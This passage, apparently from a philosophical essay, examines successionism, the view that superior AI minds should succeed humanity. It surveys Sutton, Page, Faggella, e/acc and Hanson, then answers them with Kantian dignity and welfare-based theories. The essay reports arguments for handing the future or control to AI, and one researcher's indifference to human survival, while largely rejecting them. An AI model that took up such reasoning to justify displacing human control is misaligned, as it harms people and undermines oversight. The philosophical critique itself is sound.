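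Sutton has moral reasons as well. He told Patel that humanity's record is far from perfect and that people should not feel entitled to a good future because they were here first. He also thinks that people who insist on one vision of the global future will end up in conflict with those who want another. But he said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, a condition that would rule out most ways of replacing humanity. When discussing people who would rather populate the planet with machines, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in *AI* (2024) that "we could take a vote on that". A vote would show whether humans had consented, though it wouldn't determine what they are worth.

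### Successors with better lives

A successionist can argue that replacing humans would be good because their successors would be happier. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes the evolutionary biologist Gregory Paul and the AI specialist Earl Cox, who summed up the human predicament as "First we suffer, then we die." A machine need not get cancer or watch its parents lose their memories, and it might enjoy things that no human can imagine. If a good life is good whoever lives it, a world of such machines could contain far more good than this one. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has made a similar utilitarian argument.

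This version depends on the assumptions that the successors would be conscious, that their lives would go well, and that their gains could make up for what humans lost. The last assumption is easy to overlook. The suffering that Paul and Cox describe is a reason to cure people, but a woman with arthritis gains nothing from being replaced by a happy machine.

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, makes consciousness an explicit condition for humanity stepping aside. In his interview with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, he described humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. If the new minds weren't conscious, stepping aside would end every human life and add no good ones. It would also be hard to find out in time whether they were conscious. A system that has learned from human writing can describe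 joy fluently whether or not it feels any, so its own claims wouldn't be enough to justify replacing humanity.

### Successors with greater capacities

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, seems to have cared about more than happiness. Max Tegmark reports in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page argued with Musk at a party and called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel dates the dispute to 2015 and notes that Page accused Musk of "speciesism", or favouring his own species without good reason. The public knows Page's argument mainly through other people's accounts, so it is unclear how he would defend it.

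Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has developed the idea in more detail. In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he describes his "Worthy Successor" interview series as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future". He defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He asks for two traits in particular, consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing and to generate new kinds of experience and value. A machine that defeated humanity and then made paperclips forever would not qualify.

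Samuel attended a symposium that Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asked whether people should let AI carry the flame if AI could take it much further. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said that humans should merge with AI, though only a select group would make it through the change. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived. He said that AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

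Samuel writes that this is not a fringe view, and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. Her report is good evidence that some people in the industry hold the view, but weaker evidence of how many do, since guests didn't have to agree with their host. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told attendees that he wanted AI to remain a tool.

The best argument for Faggella's view is that humans may be unable to imagine most of what is valuable. A snail can't appreciate a string quartet or a friendship. If snails had stopped evolution at snails, they would have prevented both without knowing it. Humans who insist on staying in charge may be making the same mistake. But music and friendship didn't require snails to die out. The argument gives people a reason to make room for new minds, but a successionist would still have to show that there isn't room for both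 those minds and humans.

This version must also assume that greater capacities give their possessor a stronger claim to exist. People don't accept that about one another. For example, a brilliant surgeon has no claim on the life of a patient who can't read. Some philosophers think that a large enough difference in capacities would bring a higher moral status, but beings with the lower status would still have worth.

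Faggella's definition also rests on human judgement, because it depends on what "you" would gladly prefer. If humans can judge value well enough to recognise a worthy successor, their grasp of value is not so limited after all. Otherwise, they could easily mistake a persuasive impostor for one.

### The direction of the universe

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts on X as Based Beff Jezos, started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Vox reports that he calls it a "meta-religion" and speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems. On this view, people should develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even if this harms humanity. Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He draws on thermodynamics, particularly the idea that matter tends to organise itself into systems that capture and use more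 energy.

Sutton tells a similar story without the thermodynamics, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He told Patel that humans can make intelligent children but don't understand how that intelligence works, whereas designers will understand the minds they build and can improve them deliberately. This doesn't yet fit the AI systems that people have built, because engineers train them on data and often can't explain what the training has produced. Patel also worried about giving so much power to entities that nobody fully understands.

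Anyone who argues that humans should give way to better minds because the universe is heading that way has to show that the universe has this direction, that the direction is good, and that humans ought to serve it. Physics does not establish the last two claims. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the universe is heading towards a cold state in which energy is evenly spread, but few people think we have a duty to bring that about sooner.

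Measures of complexity don't help much either. One standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pattern. Random noise scores highest because no program shorter than the noise itself can produce it, so television static counts as more complex than a nature film. A measure that rewards order would favour a perfect crystal. Most defenders of cosmic evolution want neither. They can reply that they mean the rich, open-ended complexity found in forests and cities, and that it includes respect for the individuals within it. That is a better ideal, but they have now chosen among kinds of complexity by asking which is valuable, so their conclusion rests on their values rather than on the direction of the universe.

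This version doesn't require the machines to be conscious, since unconscious ones could capture energy just as well. Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, never value from a cosmic vantage point. This objection counts against a universe of unconscious machines but not against one of conscious machines, because things could have value to them too.

### Why some stage must have final value

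The scaffolding claim goes further than most of these arguments, because it denies that humans have any worth apart from what they lead to. If a stage has worth only because of the stage that follows it, the same would probably be true of our successors, since Moravec expected machines to keep improving themselves and Sutton expects AIs to design other AIs. Each superintelligence would then have worth only because of the next one.

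If the series never ends, none of its members has any worth to pass back. They are like people who each promise to repay a debt once the next person pays them, though nobody has any money. Aristotle similarly says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, their desire would be empty. So if the series has any worth, something in it must have final value, and the successionist again needs to identify a feature that humans lack and that gives a successor this value.

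The successionist could set the threshold for mattering for one's own sake above the human level, perhaps at understanding the whole of physics. But then a child's pain would not matter for the child's sake, which is much harder to believe than any theory that could support the threshold. The successor would also be at risk, since its own successor might set a higher threshold.

A more plausible view is that humans have final value and their successors would have more of it. Someone who holds this view has given up the scaffolding claim that humans are only a means. The successionist then has to defend trading one group of beings for another.

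Another reply is that the whole process of growth has value, as a symphony may have a value that its separate movements lack. Humans would then be part of what matters, just as a slow movement is part of the symphony and not only a way to reach the finale. But the slow movement has to end before the finale begins, so someone who takes this view can say that humanity was valuable and that its time is over. The comparison fails here, because humans could go on living after other minds had arrived.

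### What evolutionary precedent justifies

Successionists often point out that species have always given way to others. Sutton suggested to Patel that modern humans might be like the Neanderthals, whom he described as having given rise to *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals were mostly our cousins and not our ancestors, so their disappearance looks more like a rival dying out than ancestors giving way to their descendants. Even if they had been our ancestors, their disappearance would not justify anything. If a band of modern humans killed a Neanderthal woman for her cave, the later achievements of *Homo sapiens* did not make that acceptable, and her life had value even though another species would outlast hers.

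The economist Robin Hanson makes a more careful argument from evolution. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. Hanson counts future AIs as literal descendants because they are inheriting human culture. In general Darwinian theory, he says, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier one and was partly caused by it, and DNA is only one way of passing on similarity.

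This definition is very broad. Hanson accepts that if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles along, those pebbles are technically your descendants, though not very valuable ones. Descent in this sense can't be what makes something worth indulging, and Hanson adds further criteria, such as how much a descendant inherits and how widely it is likely to spread. These criteria identify which descendants would extend someone's influence, but not why anyone should want that. One reply to the essay is that people rarely care about descendants as such and are attached instead to particular people and to humanity in general. Hanson's distinction between rivals and descendants will also become less clear if powerful AIs arrive while the people who built them are still alive, because the AIs would then be both.

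Kinship also doesn't make it safe to hand over power. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that people would be right to worry if they expected the next generation to be Nazis. Sutton thinks whether to regard AIs as offspring is "our choice". If so, people who don't regard them that way aren't making a mistake. Even if AIs are like offspring, it doesn't follow that they are entitled to take what humans have. A father may be proud that his daughter is a better doctor than he was, but he doesn't think her success entitles her to the house he lives in.

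### AI minds that matter alongside humans

If some future AI could suffer or enjoy its existence, its interests would matter too. Many people find this the most persuasive part of successionism, but it doesn't follow that humans may be discarded. A second child's claims on its parents don't cancel the first child's. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) suggests that an exclusive focus on human welfare may be "objectionable and unwise". He is criticizing the exclusiveness, so someone could fully agree with him and still insist that humans continue to exist.

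Whether humans should stay in control is a separate question from whether they should survive. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and change their priorities in response, partly because they might be more virtuous than people. In a post reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejects any "handover" of society to AI and wants all humans to have greater agency. Neither position requires believing that humans are worthless.

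Critics of successionism sometimes compare humanity to a forest. Suppose someone offers to replace a forest you love with plastic plants and drones, and promises more of whatever you say you like about it, such as greenness or birdsong. You would probably refuse, even if you couldn't say exactly what would be missing. The critics conclude that people should be equally suspicious of anyone who lists what is good about humans and offers a machine with more of everything on the list.

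Defenders of successionism answer that a plastic forest is a bad forest. They ask the critic to imagine a good replacement, with living trees the size of redwoods, walkways between the branches, more animals and no mosquitoes. Loggers have cut down many American forests several times, and plenty of people would be glad to see such a forest replace a thin second-growth wood. Similarly, someone might one day know an AI so kind and thoughtful that she would rather leave the future to it than have children. They also object to the idea that humans may protect their place in the world without justifying themselves, because AIs and the companies that build them could claim the same right.

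These replies show that the forest comparison can't rule out every possible successor. But the improved forest is attractive because people would still be there to walk through it, or because the animals would thrive. Replacing a forest with a better one wrongs nobody as long as the creatures in it aren't harmed, whereas replacing humanity would remove the very beings who can be wronged. The woman who chooses an AI as her heir gives up only her own line of descent and gains no authority over her neighbours' children.

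The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça consider a more modest form of succession in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that people should therefore prevent human extinction. They also ask whether advanced AI could carry on what is valuable about humans if a catastrophe made extinction unavoidable. People can plan for that case without agreeing to bring extinction closer.

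Their proposal depends on human worth, because otherwise a successor would have nothing worth carrying on. It also sets a higher standard than the one the AI researcher at Faggella's symposium accepted. If humans are valuable because they feel, think and reason, a machine that had absorbed every human book but experienced nothing would preserve a record of human life without continuing what made that life valuable.

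## Persons as ends in themselves

Replacing humanity with better minds makes sense only if one can weigh the gains against the losses. Immanuel Kant denied that anyone can weigh persons in this way. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that every person is an "end in itself", someone others must take into account for her own sake, whatever else they want.

Kant reached this claim by asking what morality would have to be like if it were real. Most advice depends on what someone wants, and Kant called this kind of advice a hypothetical imperative. For example, a man who wants to keep his teeth should brush them, but the advice doesn't apply to a man who doesn't care about his teeth. Moral requirements seem different, because a debtor ought to repay his friend whether or not he wants to. Kant called such a requirement a categorical imperative. It can't depend on a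 goal that someone happens to have, so he concluded that it must rest on something of absolute worth.

He then looked for something that could have such worth. The things people want have worth only because someone wants them. Desires don't qualify either, since Kant thought any rational being would rather be free of them. Natural things without reason have worth only as means, so that left persons. He added that all human beings already regard their own existence as an end, and that every other rational being does so on the same grounds, so the principle holds for everyone. He admitted that he was only assuming the claim about other rational beings and promised to support it later in the book.

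### The word "merely"

Kant's Formula of Humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Kant used "humanity" to mean rational nature, not the biological species.

The rule allows people to use one another, and Kant's example of a false promise shows the limit. Suppose Daniel needs £500 for his rent and asks his colleague Ruth for a loan, sincerely promising to repay her in June. He is using Ruth as a means, but she knows what he is asking and can refuse. If she agrees, she is also acting to tide him over until June.

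Suppose instead that Daniel says the same words but knows that he will never repay her. Ruth still hands over the money and may feel just as generous, but the loan she agreed to doesn't exist. In Kant's terms, Daniel has used her merely as a means. She can't share the end of his action, because his plan works only as long as she doesn't know what it is.

The lie is wrong even if Daniel spends the money on medicine for his daughter, if Ruth is so rich that she never misses it, or if he wins the lottery and pays her back after all. The honest loan was permissible even if Daniel later loses his job and never repays her. Whether each act is permissible depends on whether Ruth could knowingly take part in the plan, not on how much she gains or loses by it.

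Treating people as ends also requires helping them. Kant thought that people must make the ends of others their own as far as they can, so a motorist who drives past an injured cyclist fails to treat the cyclist as an end, even without using the cyclist for anything. The duty to help is looser than the duty not to deceive, because it leaves people some choice about whom to help and how much.

### Price and dignity

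Kant imagined a community of rational beings living under moral laws that they all give themselves. He wrote that everything in this community has "either a price or a dignity". Something equivalent can replace whatever has a price, but nothing can replace what has dignity.

Kant said that skill and hard work have a market price because they serve people's needs. Wit and a lively imagination have what he called an affective price because people enjoy them. He thought that keeping promises and helping others on principle have an inner worth that doesn't depend on their results. He also thought that rational beings have dignity because of their autonomy, which is the ability to govern oneself by principles that one could will everyone to follow.

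Bader points out in *The dignity of humanity* that persons have both a price and a dignity. They are useful, and in that respect one can replace another, but they also matter beyond their usefulness. A bank can therefore put a price on a clerk's work, and a computer program may do the same work for less, but neither fact determines what the clerk is worth.

This is also why persons aren't replaceable. When a bakery's delivery driver dies, the owner can hire someone who knows the roads equally well, but that doesn't make up for the loss of the man who died. The grandmother's ring was also irreplaceable, but only because a family was attached to it, whereas a driver with no friends or relatives has as much dignity as anyone else.

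### Korsgaard's regress argument

Many readers have wanted a fuller argument than Kant gives for the worth of persons. Christine Korsgaard offered one in *Kant's Formula of Humanity*, first published in 1986. Her argument works backwards from the value of what people choose, such as spending Saturdays restoring an old motorbike, to the value of the people who choose it.

1. A rational agent can't decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good, so the woman takes her project to be good.
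2. Restoring the motorbike isn't good in itself. Like most human ends, it appeals to her because of her particular inclinations, and someone else could reasonably leave the bike to rust.
3. Something else must therefore make it good.
4. Her desire alone can't do so, since people also have desires, such as a craving for cigarettes, that they don't regard as good reasons to act. The project is good because she has rationally chosen it.
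5. She is therefore treating her own power of rational choice as able to confer value.
6. This power is the condition of the value of everything she chooses, and its own value doesn't depend on any further condition. She must therefore value it for its own sake.
7. Other people have the same power, so she must value it in them too.

Ridge's *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?* quotes Korsgaard's description of rational nature as "the unconditioned condition of the goodness of anything". Her argument is ambitious because it starts from something everyone does, which is to choose ends for reasons. If she is right, any being that does this is already committed to valuing persons. On her account, even a man who believes that nothing matters assumes that he matters when he makes himself breakfast. Street's theory could not guarantee that every such being has this commitment.

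### Conferring value without having it

In *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007), the philosopher Rae Langton raises a difficulty for the regress argument. Even if all the goodness in the world came from human choices, it wouldn't follow that the people who made those choices were valuable themselves. Similarly, a registrar can marry a couple without being married herself.

Langton discusses Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian student of Kant's philosophy who wrote to him in despair in 1791. A man she loved had grown cold after she confessed to deceiving him about an earlier relationship. Kant replied with advice about truthfulness. In 1793 she wrote again, saying she did her duty easily but no longer wanted anything and felt superfluous to herself. Kant didn't answer, and sent her letters to a friend's daughter as a warning. Maria killed herself ten years later.

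Maria mattered no less as her despair deepened. Her value should have shrunk if people are valuable because they value themselves, or because they choose ends and care about them. Her case supports Langton's view that a person's value doesn't depend on anyone conferring it, including the person herself.

Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, answers the general objection by giving up the principle that whatever is the condition of all value must be valuable. Instead she asks what it is to value a person. People value a rare stamp by keeping it safe, but they value a person by treating her interests and choices as important. When the woman gives up her Saturdays for the motorbike only because the project matters to her, she is already valuing herself. She doesn't need to infer her own value from her power to confer it. The comparison with the registrar therefore fails, because marrying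 couples isn't a way of being married, whereas taking someone's projects seriously is a way of valuing that person.

Maria is a harder case because she had almost stopped caring about her own interests. One reply draws on Korsgaard's comparison of the worth of persons to citizenship. A citizen who loses all interest in politics still has the right to vote. Similarly, Maria still had the power of choice, so anyone who claims respect for having that power must respect her too.

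This reply explains why others had to respect Maria. Langton can still object that it reverses the explanation, because they had to respect her for her worth, which didn't depend on their commitments. Having to regard oneself as valuable is also different from being valuable. A climber stranded on a ledge may have to believe he can make a jump in order to attempt it, but the jump may still be too far. Korsgaard thinks this difference doesn't arise here, because value comes from valuing and there is no separate fact about value for people to get wrong. Anyone who thinks there are such facts will find the argument incomplete.

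### Whether choice needs something good to choose

Donald Regan makes a different objection in *The Value of Rational Nature* (2002). Suppose a man must choose between looking after his sick brother and counting the blades of grass on his lawn. If neither has any value until he chooses it, he has no basis for choosing. It is hard to see why the power to make such arbitrary choices would be precious. Regan thinks rational nature is worth having because it lets people recognise and respond to things that are already good.

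Korsgaard's later work contains an answer. She says that people begin with natural needs and attachments, and treat what is good for themselves and those they love as simply good. The man loves his brother, so he has a basis for choosing. Regan could then ask whether the man loves his brother because something in the brother is worth loving. Most people would say that he does, and that choosing has little to do with it.

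Regan's objection is strong against the claim that choice creates all value, but weaker against the claim that the people who choose matter. A father may believe that music was good long before his daughter took up the violin, and also that he should respect her preference for the violin over the piano simply because it is hers.

Regan's own account would also make human worth less secure. If rational nature matters because it can appreciate what is good, a mind that could appreciate far more would seem to matter far more, and a successionist could use this to argue that such minds should replace humans. Korsgaard's account doesn't have this result, because a being's choices don't deserve more respect just because it is cleverer.

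### Why other people count

Someone might accept that he must value his own power of choice and still ask why he should value anyone else's. Korsgaard replies that this question treats humanity as a valuable property, like intelligence, when it is more like citizenship. A woman can prize her own intelligence without caring whether her neighbour has any, but she can't say that being a citizen gives her a vote and deny that it gives her neighbour one. Likewise, if she thinks her aims count because she is a rational being, she must accept that other rational beings' aims count for the same reason. On this view, forcing someone to do something is like taking away his vote, and deceiving him is like tampering with his ballot.

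A determined egoist can avoid this conclusion by not claiming that his aims count. He pursues what he wants, as a tiger does. His position is consistent, but if a thief takes his wallet, he can say only that he dislikes losing it, not that the thief has wronged him. Few people can consistently live this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* explains, the jurist Samuel Pufendorf argued a century before Kant that people who make claims on one another already treat each other as beings who can answer for what they do. Pufendorf wrote that the last and most effective reply to an insulting person is usually "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself".

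### Dignity as a standing

Some scholars doubt that Kant made the regress argument. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, reads the passage as only a survey of things that might be ends in themselves, and denies that persons are special because they confer value. On this reading, the argument is Korsgaard's rather than Kant's, though it may still succeed. Bader also rejects the regress reading and argues that dignity isn't a kind of value.

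One of Bader's reasons is that values allow trade-offs. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing one person for his organs. If dignity were a valuable property, there would be more of it in five people than in one, so the surgeon's respect for dignity would give her a reason to kill. Giving each person infinite value would rule out sacrificing a person for a painting, but not sacrificing one person for others. Bader cites Robert Nozick's remark that if Kant had thought in this way, he would have told people to minimise the use of humanity simply as a means, instead of telling them not to use it that way. An instruction to minimise such use could require someone to use one person to prevent five others from being used.

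Bader instead treats dignity as a standing that limits what others may do. He argues that in Kant's theory, goodness belongs to states of affairs that people can bring about, such as someone's being happy. A person is not such a state of affairs. She already exists, and others have to pursue their aims within the limits her existence sets. Similarly, a driver respects red lights by stopping at them, not by trying to produce as much stopping as possible.

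On this account, to have dignity is to belong to the group whose members may treat one another only in ways that all of them could adopt. Bader thinks a being belongs to the group if it is capable of acting morally, whether or not it does. Even a thief keeps his dignity, because morality protects the same group that it binds. If stealing put him outside the group, he would no longer have a duty not to steal.

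Oliver Sensen goes further in *Kant on Human Dignity* (2011). According to Kumar's *Kant on the Ground of Human Dignity* (2021), Sensen denies that any feature of human beings gives them dignity. In Sensen's view, they have it because the moral law demands respect for them. Kumar objects that Kant also calls autonomy the ground of dignity, and Kumar thinks that the moral law and people's ability to give it to themselves both help explain dignity.

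For most of its history, the word "dignity" meant high rank. Formosa, in *Kantian Ethics, Dignity and Perfection*, quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks that modern law keeps this meaning but gives the rank to everybody: "Every man a duke, every woman a queen". Reading dignity as a rank or standing also helps answer the biomass claim. Chemical analysis of a human body would not detect dignity, but this doesn't show that the person had none, since the analysis would not detect citizenship either.

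Citizens have votes because a constitution gives them votes, so we can ask what gives persons their standing. Bader stresses that Kant's arguments about humanity show only that persons have dignity if morality is real. In the last part of the *Groundwork*, Kant tried to show that morality is real by arguing that rational beings are free. Mackie would reject that argument, and dignity with it. Kant also held that free agents belong to an "intelligible world" outside the chain of natural causes, and an account of human worth that needed such a world would be open to the biomass claim. Korsgaard's version requires only that human beings can stop before acting on an impulse, ask whether it gives them a good reason, and act on the answer. Evolution could have produced that ability, as it produced others.

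The account also gives less guidance when no one is using anyone else merely as a means. If a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five, the crew violate no one's dignity whichever they choose. Most people think the crew should go to the five, and a Kantian needs a further principle to explain why.

### Why humans need not be the cleverest

Kant's account is a more direct answer to the scaffolding claim than the alternatives are, because the claim that humans are only a means contradicts the Formula of Humanity. If the builders of a superintelligence deceived or forced others into giving up their lives or their future for its sake, an excellent result would not excuse them, just as the medicine did not excuse Daniel.

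The account also doesn't depend on humans being more intelligent than everything else. Bader points to a passage in *The Metaphysics of Morals* where Kant says that understanding and the ability to set ends give human beings an advantage over other animals, but that this advantage gives them only a price, based on how useful they are. Machines that reason better than people may therefore have a higher price, but moral standing doesn't depend on price or increase with ability.

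Kant applied this to a "supreme head" of the moral community, a being with no needs and unlimited power, whom his readers would have recognised as God. He wrote that even the highest being must judge human beings by what makes up their absolute worth. If a perfect being isn't entitled to treat people merely as means, a very fast and knowledgeable one isn't either.

A being that can act on moral principles can owe things to others and answer for what it does, which is a reason to make that capacity the threshold for dignity. A successionist could object that Kant simply put the threshold where humans can reach it. Greater intelligence might help a being work out its duties, but it wouldn't make the being any more subject to them. By the same reasoning, an AI system that could act on moral principles would have the same standing as a human. The standing of humans who can't do so needs further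 argument.

### Macklin's objection

In a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a "useless concept". She argued that in medical ethics the word is either merely a slogan or another term for respect for persons or their autonomy, as when doctors ask for a patient's consent. Some people say that medical students should respect the dignity of the corpses they learn on. Macklin replied that a corpse has no autonomy, and that the relatives' wishes are a better reason to treat it with care. The psychologist Steven Pinker also dismissed dignity, calling it "a squishy, subjective notion".

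People use the word "dignity" for several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes composure, living up to standards, high social rank, and the worth or status that all humans share. Formosa similarly separates the dignity people achieve by behaving well, which comes in degrees, from the dignity they have simply as persons, which doesn't.

Formosa thinks the best answer to Macklin is a coherent and useful conception of dignity, and he develops Kant's for that purpose. Kant's conception explains some wrongs that autonomy, in the usual medical sense of making one's own decisions, does not. Suppose two surgeons make fun of a patient's body while she is under anaesthetic, and she never finds out. They haven't overridden any decision of hers, but they have treated her with contempt. Macklin could rightly say that they failed to show respect for persons, but if that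 includes recognising a standing that all persons share and nobody may trade away, she is still using the concept of dignity under another name. Her advice is still useful when someone says "dignity" to end an argument without explaining what is wrong.

### Other animals

Kant classed animals without reason as things that have worth only as means. Korsgaard rejects this in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), although she still believes that only humans can act on moral principles. She argues that people treat themselves as ends in two ways, an argument she also sketches in *Valuing Our Humanity*. When a woman makes a choice, she expects others to respect it, and only a rational being can make that claim. But she also treats what is good for her as worth pursuing. She eats because she is hungry and takes a painkiller because her tooth hurts. In doing so, Korsgaard argues, the woman assumes that the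 good of a creature like her matters, meaning a creature for whom things can go well or badly. A dog with toothache is also such a creature, so by her argument the dog is an end in itself too.

Dogs can't help make moral laws, but those laws can still protect them, just as laws that only adults vote for can protect children. A dog also can't agree to a plan or refuse it, as Ruth could. Korsgaard suggests that people should treat animals only in ways the animals could plausibly accept if they could consider the matter.

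A critic can reply that the woman values relief from pain only because the pain belongs to a rational being, so taking a painkiller doesn't commit her to any view about dogs' pain. But most people don't think about their own pain that way. A patient who expects a fever to leave her delirious for a week will want her doctors to relieve her pain during that week, even though she won't be able to reason or make choices. She seems to value that relief because she is a creature that can suffer.

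Korsgaard also denies that the capacity for morality makes humans superior to other animals, since it makes them capable of evil as well as good. She thinks that what is good for a creature depends on its nature, and uses this to question John Stuart Mill's claim that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied. Poetry isn't good for a pig, so a pig misses nothing by living without it, just as a human misses nothing by not rooting about in fresh straw, which pigs love. If she is right, our inability to enjoy the pleasures of a far greater mind would not make our lives second-rate.

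## Worth grounded in experience and welfare

Korsgaard's dog with toothache matters because its life can go badly for it. Many philosophers, most of them utilitarians, think humans matter only because their lives can go well or badly for them. How well a life goes for the one who lives it is called welfare, or well-being. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, but on each theory a being matters because it has a stake in how things go.

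A newborn with colic shows the appeal of the view. She can't reason, keep a promise or claim a rank, but we can agree that her pain is bad for her without knowing whether she has a soul. Evolution explains why she can feel pain, but that doesn't make the pain any less bad. It would matter just as much if she were useful to someone, or if there were a cleverer baby or a happier machine. The view therefore answers the biomass claim without assuming that humans have some special property, and it includes almost every human. The clearest exceptions are people who have permanently lost consciousness.

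Having experiences may not be enough to give a being moral worth. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, published by Qureshi and Wiblin, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen described a creature fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is an occasional faint brightness. It feels no pleasure or pain and wants nothing, so it is hard to see what anyone could do for its sake, and Mogensen doubts that it has any claim on us. He also discussed David Chalmers's "philosophical Vulcans", conscious beings who have intellectual and moral aims but never feel emotion, pleasure or pain. Mogensen agrees with Chalmers that it would be wrong to kill millions of them to give a hamster a treat.

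If that is right, pleasure and pain aren't the only things that matter. The Vulcans may have welfare because their aims can succeed or fail, or they may matter because they govern their own lives, a reason closer to Kant's. Mogensen thinks a being might have desires, and therefore welfare, without being conscious. In that case, Rees's condition that humans step aside only for conscious minds would exclude some machines that matter.

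### Equal consideration of interests

Peter Singer, the best-known living defender of this approach, states its central principle in *Practical Ethics* (1979): when deciding what to do, people should give equal weight to the like interests of everyone their actions affect.

Equal consideration doesn't always mean equal treatment. In one of Singer's examples, a rescuer has two doses of morphine and finds two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and one in slight pain from a gash. Giving each victim one dose would be equal treatment. But after one dose, the woman with the crushed leg is still in much more pain than the other victim, so a rescuer who weighs their pain equally gives her both.

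Like Rachels, Singer gives equal pain equal weight regardless of species, but doesn't conclude that all lives are equally valuable. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he has said that a sentient AI would need a moral status at least like that of animals, and perhaps closer to that of most humans.

The principle forbids discounting a person's interests because of her sex, intelligence or species. But it does not protect her if so many other beings would gain from her death that their interests, fairly weighed, outweigh hers.

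### Subjects of a life

The American philosopher Tom Regan thought this gave individuals too little protection. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that individuals themselves have value, beyond the value of what happens in their lives. He called a being a "subject of a life" if it has beliefs, desires, memories and a sense of its own future, feels pleasure and pain, and acts to get what it wants. Its life must also go well or badly for it, regardless of its usefulness to others. He thought normal mammals over a year old meet this description.

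Regan held that all subjects of a life have equal inherent value. A genius has no more of it than a child with a learning disability or a dog, and nobody may harm any of them merely to produce a better overall outcome. His condition for mattering concerns welfare, but the protection he attached to it resembles the protection Kant attached to dignity. Regan considered being a subject of a life sufficient for inherent value but not necessary, and he wanted people to give newborns the benefit of the doubt.

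Regan did accept that some individuals have more to lose than others. If an overloaded lifeboat held four people and a dog, he would put the dog overboard, or even a million dogs, because death would harm each dog less than it would harm any of the people. If a mind had far more to lose than any human, it could use the same reasoning to claim the humans' seats. But Regan meant this reasoning for emergencies in which someone must die whatever anyone does, so it would not entitle such a mind to create the emergency.

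### Cups and their contents

Regan compared the utilitarian's idea of an individual to a cup that may hold something sweet or bitter, where only the liquid has value. He imagined a man with a rich, bad-tempered old aunt who wants to go on living. If the man could kill her painlessly and secretly and give much of her money to a children's hospital, the sum of welfare might well rise. Regan thought that any theory that would justify the killing leaves out the aunt's own value.

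Replaceability is the most extreme form of the problem. Suppose a farmer kills a contented hen without pain or fear and replaces her with an equally contented one. The farm has as much welfare as before, so a simple utilitarian has nothing to regret. Singer described total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, in similar terms. He said it is as if animals and people were vessels for welfare, and breaking one didn't matter so long as its contents could be poured into another without spilling. He thought this was close to the truth about animals with no sense of their own future. In his view, humans are different because they want things for their future, and death prevents them from getting those things.

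That answer makes replacing a person harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. A new person would also have wants, and would satisfy many of them. Singer also needs to claim that creating and satisfying a new want doesn't make up for thwarting an existing one.

Wilson (2006), in *Respect of Utilitarianism*, replies that Regan's cup analogy misrepresents pleasure. Liquid can exist outside a cup, but a pleasure is a state of the individual who feels it, so, Wilson argues, anyone who values the pleasure also values the individual. The point about pleasure is correct, but it doesn't remove the worry that individuals are replaceable. A car's redness also belongs to that particular car, yet a man who buys the car for its colour will happily exchange it for another in the same red.

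John Rawls made a related complaint in *A Theory of Justice* (1971): "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." A woman may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because she herself gains. Rawls thought that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if one person's pain and another's relief belonged to a single life. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a society contains only separate people, each with one life, and no larger being who suffers the harm and later enjoys the benefit. A person whom a utilitarian sacrifices for others therefore gets nothing in return.

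### Chappell's reply

In *Value Receptacles* (2015), the utilitarian Richard Yetter Chappell concedes that some forms of utilitarianism deserve this complaint. One holds that pleasure is good and pain bad in themselves, without reference to anyone for whom they are good or bad. Someone who relieves Bob's agony on that basis aims only to remove something bad from the universe, and Bob's benefit is a side effect. But a utilitarian can instead hold that Bob's pain is bad because it is bad for him. If she became convinced that some pain was good for him, she would no longer have this reason to remove it.

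Chappell also thinks death can be bad because it cuts off projects a person has already begun, and not only because it takes away future pleasure. This gives a utilitarian a reason not to replace someone in the prime of life with a slightly happier person.

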